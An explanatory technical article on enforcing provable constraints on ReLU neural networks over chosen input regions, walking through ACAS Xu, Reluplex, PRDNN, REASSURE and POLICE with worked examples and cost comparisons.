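# Enforcing provable constraints on neural networks in chosen input regions, and how the cost grows with network size

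## What it means to guarantee a network's behaviour in a region

Provable constraint enforcement means changing a neural network so that its output obeys a stated rule at every point in a chosen input region, and proving mathematically that it does. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit a finite set of examples, but good results on those examples don't establish what the network computes at the inputs in between. That is acceptable for many uses, but where a single wrong output could cause a collision, engineers may want a guarantee that also covers the infinitely many untested inputs.

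Aircraft collision avoidance is the usual example. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, uses measurements of its own aircraft and a nearby intruder to issue one of five advisories: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A prototype replaced the system's 2 GB lookup table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the lowest score indicates the best action.

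*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that such networks should have. One covers a head-on encounter in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they would close the gap in under a second. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no finite set of simulations can rule out a fault in a function whose inputs vary continuously.

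The distances, angles and speeds in this example make up the constrained region. The condition on the scores is the rule.

### ReLU networks as piecewise affine functions

Nearly all the methods for enforcing such rules exploit the structure of one type of network. In a ReLU network (short for rectified linear unit), each neuron first computes a pre-activation z = w·x + b, where x is the neuron's input, w a vector of weights and b a number called the bias. It then outputs max(z, 0). With the weights of a layer stacked into a matrix W, a network with two hidden layers computes

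z₁ = W₁x + b₁, h₁ = max(z₁, 0)

z₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂, h₂ = max(z₂, 0)

f(x) = W₃h₂ + b₃.

A network's depth is its number of layers, and a layer's width is its number of neurons. Every step except the max is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Without the max, the whole network would be a single affine function, however many layers it had.

The max itself does only one of two things to a number: it copies a positive pre-activation and replaces a negative one with zero. The list of signs of all pre-activations at an input, the activation pattern, therefore settles what every neuron does there. Let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer neuron whose pre-activation is positive and a 0 for each of the others, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. Then

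f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

As long as the signs stay the same, D₁ and D₂ are constants and the formula reduces to f(x) = Ax + c, with A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for any depth. The same idea covers activations with two non-zero slopes, such as the leaky ReLU. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) puts the two slopes on the diagonal in place of 1 and 0.

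A set of inputs that share one activation pattern is a linear region. Its sides are flat because, once the earlier signs are fixed, each further sign condition is a linear inequality in x. For instance, with two inputs and a single layer of three neurons, three straight lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, although three signs allow eight patterns. Neurons in deeper layers add boundaries that bend where they cross the earlier ones. On a boundary between two regions, some pre-activation is zero and the two affine formulas agree, so the function has kinks but no jumps. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, warn that authors use "linear region" in several senses. Some, for example, merge neighbouring regions that have the same affine function.

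A network can have an extremely large number of regions. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with one input and four neurons per layer whose output zigzags across the interval from 0 to 1. Each layer multiplies the number of straight pieces by four, so L layers give 4ᴸ pieces. This is a worst case with specially chosen weights. For networks with random parameters, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, Goujon and colleagues show that the expected density of regions along a line grows no faster than depth times width, for a given activation function. A method that has to list regions may therefore have far fewer to list on a typical network than in the worst case, at least along a line.

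### Polytopes, linear programs and quadratic programs

A proof about infinitely many inputs needs a finite description of the region that contains them. The usual choice is a polytope, a bounded convex region with flat sides, which can be described in two standard ways. The first lists its vertices, or corner points, v₁, …, v_P. The polytope is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages α₁v₁ + … + α_Pv_P whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The second lists the linear inequalities that define its sides. The head-on encounter is a five-dimensional box once the input ranges supply the missing upper limits, so ten inequalities or 32 vertices describe it. Converting between the two descriptions can take a lot of computation. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm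 for the general problem in either direction.

The rule must also be expressible as affine constraints, which are linear equations or inequalities in the outputs, such as g·f(x) ≤ d for a fixed vector g and number d. "Strong right has the lowest score" qualifies because it amounts to four linear inequalities that must all hold. "Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score" does not qualify, because it requires only that at least one of the other four scores be lower, and this "or" cannot be written as a set of linear inequalities that must all hold. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, faced this problem with another ACAS Xu property, which allows either of two advisories. At each point they checked, they required whichever of the two the original network already ranked higher. Any network that meets this stricter rule also meets the original one,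 but the stricter rule excludes some acceptable networks.

With the region and rule in this form, standard optimisation tools apply. A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising a linear function of some unknowns subject to linear inequalities. A quadratic program (QP) has the same kind of constraints but a quadratic objective, typically a sum of squares. Algorithms can solve LPs, and QPs with a convex objective, in time polynomial in the problem's size.

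In enforcement, the unknowns are the network's parameters, and the vertices are known. For a fixed vertex v, w·v + b is linear in w and b, so requiring a neuron's pre-activation to be at least δ at that vertex gives one linear inequality. The margin δ keeps the pre-activation away from zero. The objective keeps the change to the parameters small. For example, *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) minimises ‖Δw‖² + ‖Δb‖², the squared size of the change, which makes the problem a QP. An LP can instead minimise the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change.

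However, the output is no longer linear if the weights of two successive layers are both unknown, because it then contains products of unknowns. Linearity also fails if a sign can flip, because the output follows a different formula on each side of the flip. Much of the work on enforcement consists of ways around these two obstacles.

### From the vertices to the whole region

Checking finitely many points can guarantee a constraint at infinitely many inputs, by the following lemma. If f is affine on a polytope, so that f(x) = Ax + c there, and g·f(v) ≤ d at each vertex v, then g·f(x) ≤ d at every point x of the polytope.

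1. Any point x of the polytope is a weighted average of the vertices, x = α₁v₁ + … + α_Pv_P, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.
2. Because the weights add up to 1, the constant c can be spread over the terms: f(x) = α₁(Av₁ + c) + … + α_P(Av_P + c) = α₁f(v₁) + … + α_Pf(v_P). The output at x is the same weighted average of the outputs at the vertices.
3. Hence g·f(x) is a weighted average of numbers that are all at most d, and so is itself at most d.

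For an equation in place of an inequality, the same steps work with "equal to" for "at most".

The lemma also gives a way to show that f is affine on the polytope. A first-layer pre-activation is an affine function of x, so if it is non-negative at every vertex, it is non-negative throughout, and the same holds for non-positive values. If every first-layer neuron passes this test, each one either copies its pre-activation or outputs zero over the whole polytope, so the layer's output is affine there. The second-layer pre-activations are then affine on the polytope, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. Ataei and colleagues write this out as a proof by induction. Matching signs at the vertices are therefore sufficient for the network to be affine on the region, which is all that enforcement needs. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) presents the condition as necessary as well,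 but ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is a counterexample, since it equals x everywhere although both neurons switch at zero.

Without affinity the vertex check can fail badly. Take a network with two hidden neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1),

on the interval from 0 to 2, with the rule that f be at most 0.5. At both ends f is 0, so the rule holds at the vertices. At x = 1, however, f is 1, and the rule fails everywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The second neuron is the cause: its pre-activation x − 1 is −1 at one end and +1 at the other, so the function has a kink inside the interval. Tao and colleagues give a case in which an actual repair goes wrong in this way. They adjusted a small network so that its output respected an upper limit of 0.4 at the inputs 1.5 and 3, and at the input 2 it came to 0.532.

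One remedy is to split the region along the kinks. In the two-neuron example, f is affine on [0, 1] and on [1, 2], so checking it at 0, 1 and 2 exposes the violation. Sotoudeh and Thakur check the vertices of every linear region inside the polytope, so the number of checks grows with the number of regions.

The other remedy is to move the kink out of the region. Lowering the second neuron's bias from −1 to −2 turns its pre-activation into x − 2, which is never positive on the interval. The network then computes f(x) = x there, which still breaks the rule, but the violation can now be seen at the vertex x = 2. Reducing the first neuron's output weight from 1 to 0.25 gives f(x) = 0.25x, and the rule holds on the whole interval. The network can no longer bend inside the interval, and its output has also changed elsewhere, from −1 to −1.25 at x = 3. In a large network, such side effects can reduce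 accuracy on inputs unrelated to the rule, a loss known as drawdown.

### Verification, penalties and enforcement

Verification checks whether a network satisfies a property, without changing the network. Katz and colleagues built a solver that searches for an input that violates the property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property is proved. They proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours of computing. For the property that allows two advisories, the solver found a counterexample. Verification could not repair this fault, so they planned to retrain the network.

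The most common way to push a network towards a rule is to add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows with the size of the violation at sampled points. This takes little computation and often helps, but it does not prove that the network obeys the rule. Training balances the penalty against other errors, so a small violation may remain at the sampled points, and the loss does not include the points between them. Denser sampling does not solve the problem. Balestriero and LeCun observe that the number of points needed to establish by sampling that a network is affine in a region grows exponentially with the region's dimension.

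Fine-tuning, which continues training on a sample of problem inputs, has the same weakness. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried it on the ACAS Xu network with the known fault, using points from ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. Fine-tuning increased the number of sampled points the network got wrong from 3 to 181. Their method produced a network that satisfied the property at every point in the ten slices.

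Enforcement solves for parameters under constraints that imply the rule, so a successful run produces both the network and the proof. Applying this to a trained network that violates a specification is usually called provable repair. What a failed run proves depends on the method. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm returns no network only if no change to the chosen layer would work within the modified architecture they use. Tao and colleagues' algorithm fixes the signs in advance, so its failure shows only that no solution exists for the signs and layers it was given.

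Some methods combine the two approaches. Ataei and colleagues enforce the signs exactly, which makes the network provably affine on the region, but they train the output to meet the constraint within a tolerance ε by penalizing violations at the vertices. If training reaches that tolerance at the vertices, then by the vertex lemma it also holds inside the region, and the user has a proof of a slightly loosened constraint.

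### What the cost can depend on

The computation needed for enforcement can grow with the network's depth, its width, the input dimension and the number of vertices. Fixing every neuron's sign takes one inequality per neuron at each vertex, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLU neurons, needs 9,600 inequalities for the 32 corners of the head-on region. A wider layer has more neurons and also gives each neuron in the next layer more weights to solve for. Greater depth adds steps to a method that adjusts layers in order, because the method must pass the vertices through each adjusted layer before adjusting the next.

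Increasing the input dimension d adds weights to the first layer, which has a small direct effect on running time, but it can also add a huge number of vertices to the region. A simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, has d + 1 vertices, while a box has 2ᵈ. Balestriero and LeCun state that their method's running time is proportional to the number of vertices times the time needed to evaluate the network once. For methods of this kind, the shape of the region can matter far more than the size of the network.

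## 2017 to 2022: from exact search to linear programs

Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, could prove that an ACAS Xu network broke a safety rule, but it could not correct the network. Early repair methods used the same kind of solver to search for better weights, which gave exact answers but worked for only a few inputs. In 2021, two methods gave up some generality to use linear programs instead, which let them handle far more inputs.

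### Exact search over inputs and weights

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for LPs. It gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for the pre-activation and one for the output. Linear equations and inequalities describe the rest of the problem, including the violation the solver searches for. Simplex starts from values that break some of the variables' limits and corrects them one at a time. Reluplex also lets a neuron's two variables temporarily break the ReLU rule, such as a pre-activation of −1 with an output of 2, and corrects them in the same way. If a neuron's variables still break the rule after these corrections, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.

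Splitting on every neuron would produce 2ⁿ linear problems for n neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues report that solvers that enumerate the cases face this exponential growth in practice too. Reluplex splits only when it has to, and can often ignore most of the neurons. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

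Reluplex holds the weights fixed and searches for an input. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead held a few faulty inputs fixed and searched for the smallest change to the weights that would correct the outputs. They changed only one layer so that unknown weights would not multiply each other.

Their example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two output scores. On the input (3, 4) the hidden pre-activations are −5 and 2 and the scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second label where it should pick the first. Let w₁, …, w₄ be the changes to the four first-layer weights. The first score becomes

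ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) − ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2),

and the second score is the negative of this. The formula is itself a small ReLU network, with the weight changes as its inputs. A verifier can therefore search for changes, each of size at most r, that make the first score at least as high as the second. A binary search over r then finds the smallest change that works.

In this example the smallest change is 2/7, which switches the second neuron off and leaves both scores at zero. If the first label must score strictly higher, the first neuron must also switch on, and the smallest change rises to just over 5/7. The search is difficult because it has to consider such sign changes. Each further faulty input also adds another copy of the network to the query. The last layer is an exception because no ReLU follows it, so finding the smallest change there is an LP.

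Goldberger and colleagues alternate between repair and verification to enforce a rule on a region, since correcting a list of points does not guarantee the rule for the region's other inputs. After each repair, a verifier searches for an input that still violates the rule. If it finds one, they add that input to the list and repair the network again. If the loop ends, the final network provably obeys the rule throughout the region.

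The method did not get far beyond small cases. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that on an ACAS Xu network it could repair only three points after running for a few days. Keeping the weight changes small also did little to protect accuracy. In one application, Goldberger and colleagues removed watermarks from a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs and 150 hidden neurons. A watermark is an input that the owner has deliberately trained the network to answer oddly, as proof of ownership. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) tested the modified networks and found that accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.5% after the removal of one watermark, to 57.1% after five and to 6.7% after 25.

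One possible remedy was to spread the change over several layers. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, cut the network in two at a hidden layer and choose new values for the neurons there. The first part must produce these values from the input the network gets wrong, and the second part must turn them into the right answer. Both are single-layer problems that the earlier method can solve. In a toy example, a two-layer repair needs a total change of 2.11, while the best single-layer repair needs 2.21. Because there are infinitely many values to choose from, the tool tries points on a grid until its time runs out and returns the best repair found, which may not be the smallest.

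Refaeli and Katz tested the tool on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons. They ran 2,000 repairs of a single image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The largest weight change averaged 0.0305 when two layers were modified and 0.0307 when one was, and accuracy after repair averaged 93.97% and 93.94%. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, so modifying a second layer improved the results very little for the extra computing time. In the only trial that modified three layers, which had a one-hour limit, the largest change was 0.25 and accuracy was 88.6%.

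### Why the general problem is hard

Exact methods scale badly partly because verifying ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to confirm that a given input violates the rule, but no known method can always prove in polynomial time that no such input exists.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how a small network can encode 3-SAT, a hard logic puzzle. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three variables or negated variables. The network has one input z per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

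- Two neurons per variable compute 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1), which is 1 if the variable is true and 0 if it is false. Another two do the same for its negation.
- Two neurons per clause add up the three relevant values and cap the sum at 1.
- The output adds up the clauses.

When the inputs are all 0s and 1s, the network outputs the number of satisfied clauses. Wurm proves that an input with other values never gives a higher output than the 0s and 1s it rounds to. For a puzzle with m clauses, proving that the output never exceeds m − 1 therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution, and vice versa. The network needs only two hidden layers, and its size grows in proportion to the puzzle's.

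Repair adds a second search on top of this one. The question is now whether there are parameters such that, for every input in the region, the output obeys the rule. Wurm also limits how many parameters may change. The complexity class depends on which values the parameters can take:

- If they lie on a finite grid, repair is in the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, an easily checked condition holds?", where choices and responses are finite strings of moderate length. A solver could guess the new parameters, but checking a single guess would mean solving a whole verification problem.
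- If they can be any real numbers, repair is in ∃∀ℝ. Here the question is whether there are real numbers such that, for all real values of some other variables, a set of polynomial conditions holds. The polynomials come from multiplying unknown weights in successive layers.

These results are upper limits on the difficulty. Wurm conjectures that repair is complete for both classes, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in them. A weaker lower limit is that repair is at least as hard as verification, because it becomes verification when no changes are allowed.

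Another of Wurm's theorems shows how much difficulty comes from the unknown weights alone. For networks without ReLUs, the standard verification questions take only polynomial time. But if each weight in such a network can vary within a narrow range, deciding whether some choice of weights gives an output in a target set is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The proof needs a few weights that appear in two places in the network, and the case without such sharing is open. Wurm also points out that tools that search over continuous weights and then round them are switching from one repair problem to another.

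Hardness results like these rule out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but by themselves they do not show that exact verification or repair must take exponential time. A solver that searches case by case may have to go through 2ⁿ cases, though a faster method may exist.

### PRDNN: separate channels for signs and values

Sotoudeh and Thakur made repair tractable by separating two effects of a ReLU network's weights. The weights determine both the affine function in each linear region and the boundaries of the regions, so a small change to a weight can put an input in a different region, where a different affine function applies. Their method, PRDNN, uses two copies of the network, one to determine the functions and the other to determine the boundaries.

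1. The first copy, the activation channel, processes the input as usual. Only the signs of its pre-activations matter.
2. The second copy, the value channel, receives the same input and produces the output. Each of its neurons passes on its pre-activation if the matching neuron in the activation channel is active, and outputs zero if it is not. The sign of its own pre-activation plays no role.
3. Both copies start with the original weights, so together they compute exactly the original function. The repair then changes one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel alone.

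A network with two hidden layers computes f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃. The sign matrices D₁ and D₂ now come from the activation channel, so they stay constant for a given x when the value channel changes. If a repair adds Δ to W₂, the output changes by exactly W₃D₂ΔD₁(W₁x + b₁), which is linear in Δ, however large Δ is. If W₁ changed as well, the formula would contain products of unknowns, so PRDNN repairs only one layer.

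Since the signs come from an unchanged copy, the linear regions also stay where they were. PRDNN lists every linear region inside the chosen polytope and collects the vertices of each one, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. By the vertex lemma, a rule that holds at all the key points holds throughout the polytope. A key point on the border of two regions has to be listed once for each, because different neurons are active on the two sides.

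The repair is then an LP. Let Δ now stand for the list of changes to the chosen layer, and let J_v be the matrix of derivatives of the output at key point v with respect to those parameters. The new output at v is f(v) + J_vΔ, so a rule g·f(x) ≤ d becomes

g·(f(v) + J_vΔ) ≤ d for every key point v.

The objective is either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. Repairing a region requires a piecewise affine network, but for repairs at isolated points the method also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the value channel can use the tangent line at the activation channel's value.

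The example is again f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) on the interval from 0 to 2, with the rule that f be at most 0.5. The activation channel keeps the kinks at 0 and 1, so the linear regions are [0, 1] and [1, 2] and the key points are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If the repair changes the hidden layer, it can adjust u and c in the first neuron's value-channel pre-activation, ux + c, where u starts at 1 and c at 0. Only this neuron is active in the left-hand region, so the rule at x = 1 is u + c ≤ 0.5. If the LP minimizes the largest single change, it lowers both u and c by 0.25, which also satisfies the rule at the other key points. The highest value on the interval is then 0.5.

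But the repaired function jumps at x = 0. Just to the left, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Just to the right, the first neuron is on and the output is about −0.25. An ordinary ReLU network cannot jump, because a neuron switches on only where its pre-activation is zero. In PRDNN, a neuron can switch on where its pre-activation is not zero. PRDNN still guarantees the rule, but two almost identical inputs on either side of a border can receive noticeably different outputs.

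### PRDNN's results and the number of regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired three networks. The guarantee covered single images in the first test, line segments in the second and flat slices in the third. The table gives the largest run of each test, with drawdown in percentage points.

| Network | Inputs | What the guarantee covers | Points in the LP | Time | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
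| SqueezeNet, 727,626 parameters | colour images | 752 images | 752 | 8 min 28 s | 5.3 |
| Digit classifier, 88,010 parameters | 784 pixels | 100 line segments | 16,024 | 10 min 56 s (layer 2), 18 s (layer 3) | 2.4 (layer 2), 5.9 (layer 3) |
| ACAS Xu, 13,350 parameters | 5 measurements | ten two-dimensional slices | over 150,000 | 21 s | 0 |

SqueezeNet is an image classifier, and the 752 images were photographs that such classifiers often get wrong. Before the repair, it recognised 18.6% of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair each of ten layers in turn and succeeded with seven. The solver proved that no repair exists for two of the others, and it ran out of time on the third. The table shows the best layer. Repairing the worst one lowered accuracy by 58.8 points, and repairing early layers generally did more harm than repairing late ones. Fine-tuning on the same images lowered accuracy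 by 13 to 15 points and took between 80 minutes and two and a half hours.

In the digit test, each line segment ran from a clean image to the same image in fog, so the guarantee covered every intermediate amount of fog. Repairing layer 2 also raised accuracy on 10,000 foggy images outside the guarantee from 19.5% to 62.4%, and repairing layer 3 raised it to 65.5%. Fine-tuning was more competitive in this test. One choice of settings reduced accuracy on clean images by 31 points. Another reduced it by only 3.2 points, took less than two seconds and raised accuracy on foggy images to 79.5%, but gave no guarantee for the segments.

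The ACAS Xu result looks the best but needs the most careful interpretation. The guarantee covers only the ten slices, which have zero volume in the five-dimensional region. Sotoudeh and Thakur also collected 5,466 violations from other slices. The repaired network was still wrong on 290 of them, so it still broke the safety property in the region as a whole. They measured zero drawdown on 5,466 points that they sampled in a similar way, so it is weak evidence about inputs far from the region.

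They used slices because the number of linear regions grows quickly with dimension. The theoretical results they cite suggest that an n-dimensional polytope contains on the order of mⁿ regions for a network with m neurons. Ignoring constants, a network with 300 neurons would have 300 regions along a line, 90,000 in a plane and about 2 × 10¹² in the five-dimensional space of ACAS Xu. For networks of this size, the available algorithms could list the regions only in one or two dimensions. The tests show the same trend on a small scale, with the digit classifier needing about 160 key points per line segment and the ACAS Xu network more than 15,000 per slice.

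For a given layer, running time grew with the number of key points. In layer 3 of the digit classifier, going from 1,730 key points to 16,024 raised the time from 1.7 to 18.4 seconds. Running time also depends on the size of the layer, because every weight in it is an unknown. Layer 2 has more weights, and the solver alone took 624 seconds on it with the same 16,024 key points. The ACAS Xu repair was fast despite its 150,000 points because it changed only the small last layer. For the other layers, the LP had no solution.

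### REASSURE: a patch for each region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects the output in one linear region A. On A the original network computes a known affine function, so adding an affine correction p(x) is enough to make it satisfy the constraint there. It is difficult to confine the correction to A while keeping the function continuous.

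A support network g takes care of this. It outputs 1 on A and falls to 0 a short distance outside. Suppose k inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ define the region, and let s = bᵢ − aᵢ·x be the amount by which x satisfies the i-th one. The expression

ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs)

is 1 if s is at least 0, and 0 if s is −1/γ or less. The support network adds these k values, subtracts k − 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 if x satisfies every inequality and 0 if x misses any of them by 1/γ or more. The user chooses γ, and a larger value gives a sharper edge. The patch is then

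h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K),

where K is an upper limit on the size of p over all inputs. On A, g is 1 and the formula reduces to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) = p. Where g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number and the patch disappears. The repaired network computes f + h.

REASSURE chooses the p whose largest value H on A is as small as possible. This requires constraints that hold at every point of A, for example c·x + e ≤ H if p(x) = c·x + e. One could check the vertices, but there may be a huge number of them. LP duality gives a way to avoid listing them: look for non-negative multipliers λ₁, …, λ_k such that

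λ₁a₁ + … + λ_ka_k = c and λ₁b₁ + … + λ_kb_k + e ≤ H.

If such multipliers exist, then for any x in A the value of c·x + e is λ₁(a₁·x) + … + λ_k(a_k·x) + e. Because aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, this is at most λ₁b₁ + … + λ_kb_k + e, and so at most H. Conversely, the duality theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the limit holds on all of A. The aᵢ and bᵢ are known, so the conditions are linear in the unknowns c, e, H and λ. Each constraint needs one multiplier per inequality instead of one condition per vertex. For a ten-dimensional box, that means 20 multipliers instead of 1,024 conditions.

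In the two-neuron example, REASSURE could add −0.5x on [0, 1] and 0.5x − 1 on [1, 2]. The function would then rise to 0.5 at x = 1 and fall back to 0 at x = 2, with no jump. With a sharp enough edge, the function's value at x = 3 would remain −1, whereas the earlier bias shift changed it to −1.25.

Fu and Li compared the two methods on HCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, using a network with three inputs and 125 hidden neurons. The network was required to advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They found 87 linear regions where it violated this rule. To run PRDNN in three dimensions, they had to add their own tool for listing vertices, so PRDNN's running times depend partly on their choice of tool.

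| Regions repaired | PRDNN: listing vertices | PRDNN: solving the LP | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 s | 0.10 s | 1.04 s |
| 20 | 5.81 s | 0.19 s | 1.19 s |
| 50 | 14.54 s | 0.39 s | 1.82 s |
| 87 | 25.30 s | 0.71 s | 2.46 s |

Listing the vertices took about 0.29 seconds per region throughout, far longer than solving the LP. REASSURE's time grew more slowly, but it also grew with the number of regions. Duality reduces the computation for each region but not the number of regions. A user who wants a guarantee for a chosen polytope must still find every faulty linear region inside it, and Fu and Li used a separate tool to find them. They also apply REASSURE to images with 784 pixels, but there each guarantee covers the linear region around a faulty image, and the user doesn't choose that region's size or shape.

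REASSURE and PRDNN differed more in drawdown than in speed. After all 87 repairs, HCAS accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8% with REASSURE. With PRDNN it fell to 85.6% when the repair changed the first layer and to 70.5% when it changed the last. Fu and Li also checked linear regions that had been correct under the mirror-image rule, in which the intruder comes from the right. PRDNN's last-layer repair broke 66% of them, while REASSURE broke none.

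Fu and Li tested REASSURE and PRDNN on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, using each method to correct the classifier's errors on 100 test images. Accuracy on the full 10,000-image test set rose from 98.0% to 99.0% with REASSURE and fell to 96.1% with PRDNN. Those 100 images are 1% of the test set, so correcting them accounts for the whole rise, which is not evidence of better performance on new images.

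Fu and Li prove that, if γ is large enough, a patch never turns a correct linear region into an incorrect one, but they leave open how to calculate such a γ. A large γ can also make the output change very steeply near the edge of a repaired region, because the correction has to vanish within a distance of about 1/γ.

### What is lost when the architecture changes

Both methods return a different kind of network from the one they were given. PRDNN's has twice as many parameters and takes somewhat more computation to run. It may also be discontinuous, and since it is no longer a standard ReLU network, software written for such networks may not accept it. Refaeli and Katz cite compatibility with existing tools as an advantage of their own method. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave the conversion back to a standard network as future work. The conversion is simple if the repair changes only the last layer,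 as in the ACAS Xu repair, because the hidden layers of the two channels are still identical and can be merged. There is no such shortcut for repairs to earlier layers.

REASSURE's output remains a continuous ReLU network, but it grows with every repair. On HCAS, each region added 66 parameters on average, so 87 regions added about 5,700 to a network that began with about 3,000. The patches also contain ReLU neurons, and a verifier checking another property later may have to split on each of them.

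The growth becomes prohibitive for large inputs, so Fu and Li repaired AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters in their version, by attaching the patches to a late hidden layer. This added 500,000 parameters on average, a thousandth of what patches at the input would have needed. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after 50 repairs, whereas PRDNN's repair of the last layer reduced it to 68.9%. However, the patch now covers a region of hidden-layer values. Very different images can produce similar values there, so the correction is no longer confined to one neighbourhood of the input space. Tao and colleagues later avoided these drawbacks by returning to a single set of weights in the original architecture.

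## 2022 to 2023: making one region affine by shifting biases

PRDNN and REASSURE both change the network's architecture, and covering a whole polytope also requires knowing the linear regions inside it. POLICE, which Balestriero and LeCun released in November 2022 and revised in March 2023, changes only the biases and examines the constrained region only at its vertices. However, it guarantees less, because it makes the network affine on the region without determining which affine function the network computes there. The user has to impose the rule separately.

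### Shifting the biases layer by layer

POLICE starts with the vertices v₁, …, v_P of the region and works through the hidden layers in order. In each layer it does the following:

1. Compute every neuron's pre-activation z at every vertex.
2. Take a majority vote on each neuron's sign. Set s = 1 if z is positive at half of the vertices or more, and s = −1 otherwise.
3. Shift each neuron's bias by c = s·max(0, −s·z(v₁), …, −s·z(v_P)). The maximum is the largest violation, meaning the distance from zero of the vertex value furthest on the wrong side. If no vertex is on the wrong side, the shift is zero.
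4. Pass the vertices through the layer with its new biases, apply the ReLU, and use the results as the vertices for the next layer.

The output layer has no ReLU, so it needs no shift. Each neuron has its own bias, so the shifts within a layer don't interfere with one another and POLICE needs no LP or QP solver.

On the interval from 0 to 2, the neuron z = x − 0.5 has values −0.5 and 1.5 at the two vertices. Half of them are positive, so the vote gives a plus sign. The largest violation is 0.5, and adding it to the bias gives z = x, which is never negative on the interval. A minus sign would have required a shift of −1.5, giving z = x − 2.

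Suppose this neuron's output h feeds a second-layer neuron with pre-activation 1.8 − h. With the original first-layer bias, h is 0 and 1.5 at the vertices, so the second neuron's pre-activations are 1.8 and 0.3, and it seems to need no shift. With the new bias, h is 0 and 2, so the pre-activations are 1.8 and −0.2, and the second neuron needs a shift of 0.2. POLICE finds this shift only because it corrects the first layer before examining the second. With both shifts, the network computes ReLU(2 − ReLU(x)), which equals 2 − x on the whole interval.

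This network's kinks are at 0 and 2, the ends of the interval, because the shift is just large enough to bring a neuron's value at its worst vertex v* to zero. A first-layer neuron w·x + b that needed correcting becomes w·(x − v*), so its boundary passes through v*. This leaves no margin, and a rounding error could put the boundary slightly inside the region. Ataei and colleagues allow for a margin δ in their later method.

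The majority vote doesn't always give the smaller shift. Suppose a neuron has the values 0.1, 0.1 and −5 at the corners of a triangle. The majority sign is positive, which requires a shift of 5, although a shift of −0.1 would make all three values non-positive. The size of the shift also matters outside the triangle, because changing the bias moves the neuron's boundary throughout the input space. Balestriero and LeCun describe the vote as an arbitrary choice and suggest that margins could decide the sign instead. Ataei and colleagues use two rules, one of which takes the sign of the average value. In the triangle the average is −1.6, so this rule gives a negative sign and the smaller shift. Ataei and colleagues also warn that a vote can be unstable when a region straddles a neuron's boundary, since a near-even split can flip as the weights change during training. In the first example, a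 flip would change the shift from 0.5 to −1.5 in a single step.

### Why equal signs are sufficient

After the shift, s·(z + c) is at least zero at every vertex, because c contains the largest violation. Each neuron's values at the vertices then all have the same sign, counting zero as either sign. The network is therefore affine on the whole region, by the layer-by-layer argument that follows from the vertex lemma. That argument uses only values at the vertices, so POLICE has to carry only the vertices from layer to layer. The argument also works for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies a negative value by a fixed slope instead of replacing it with zero.

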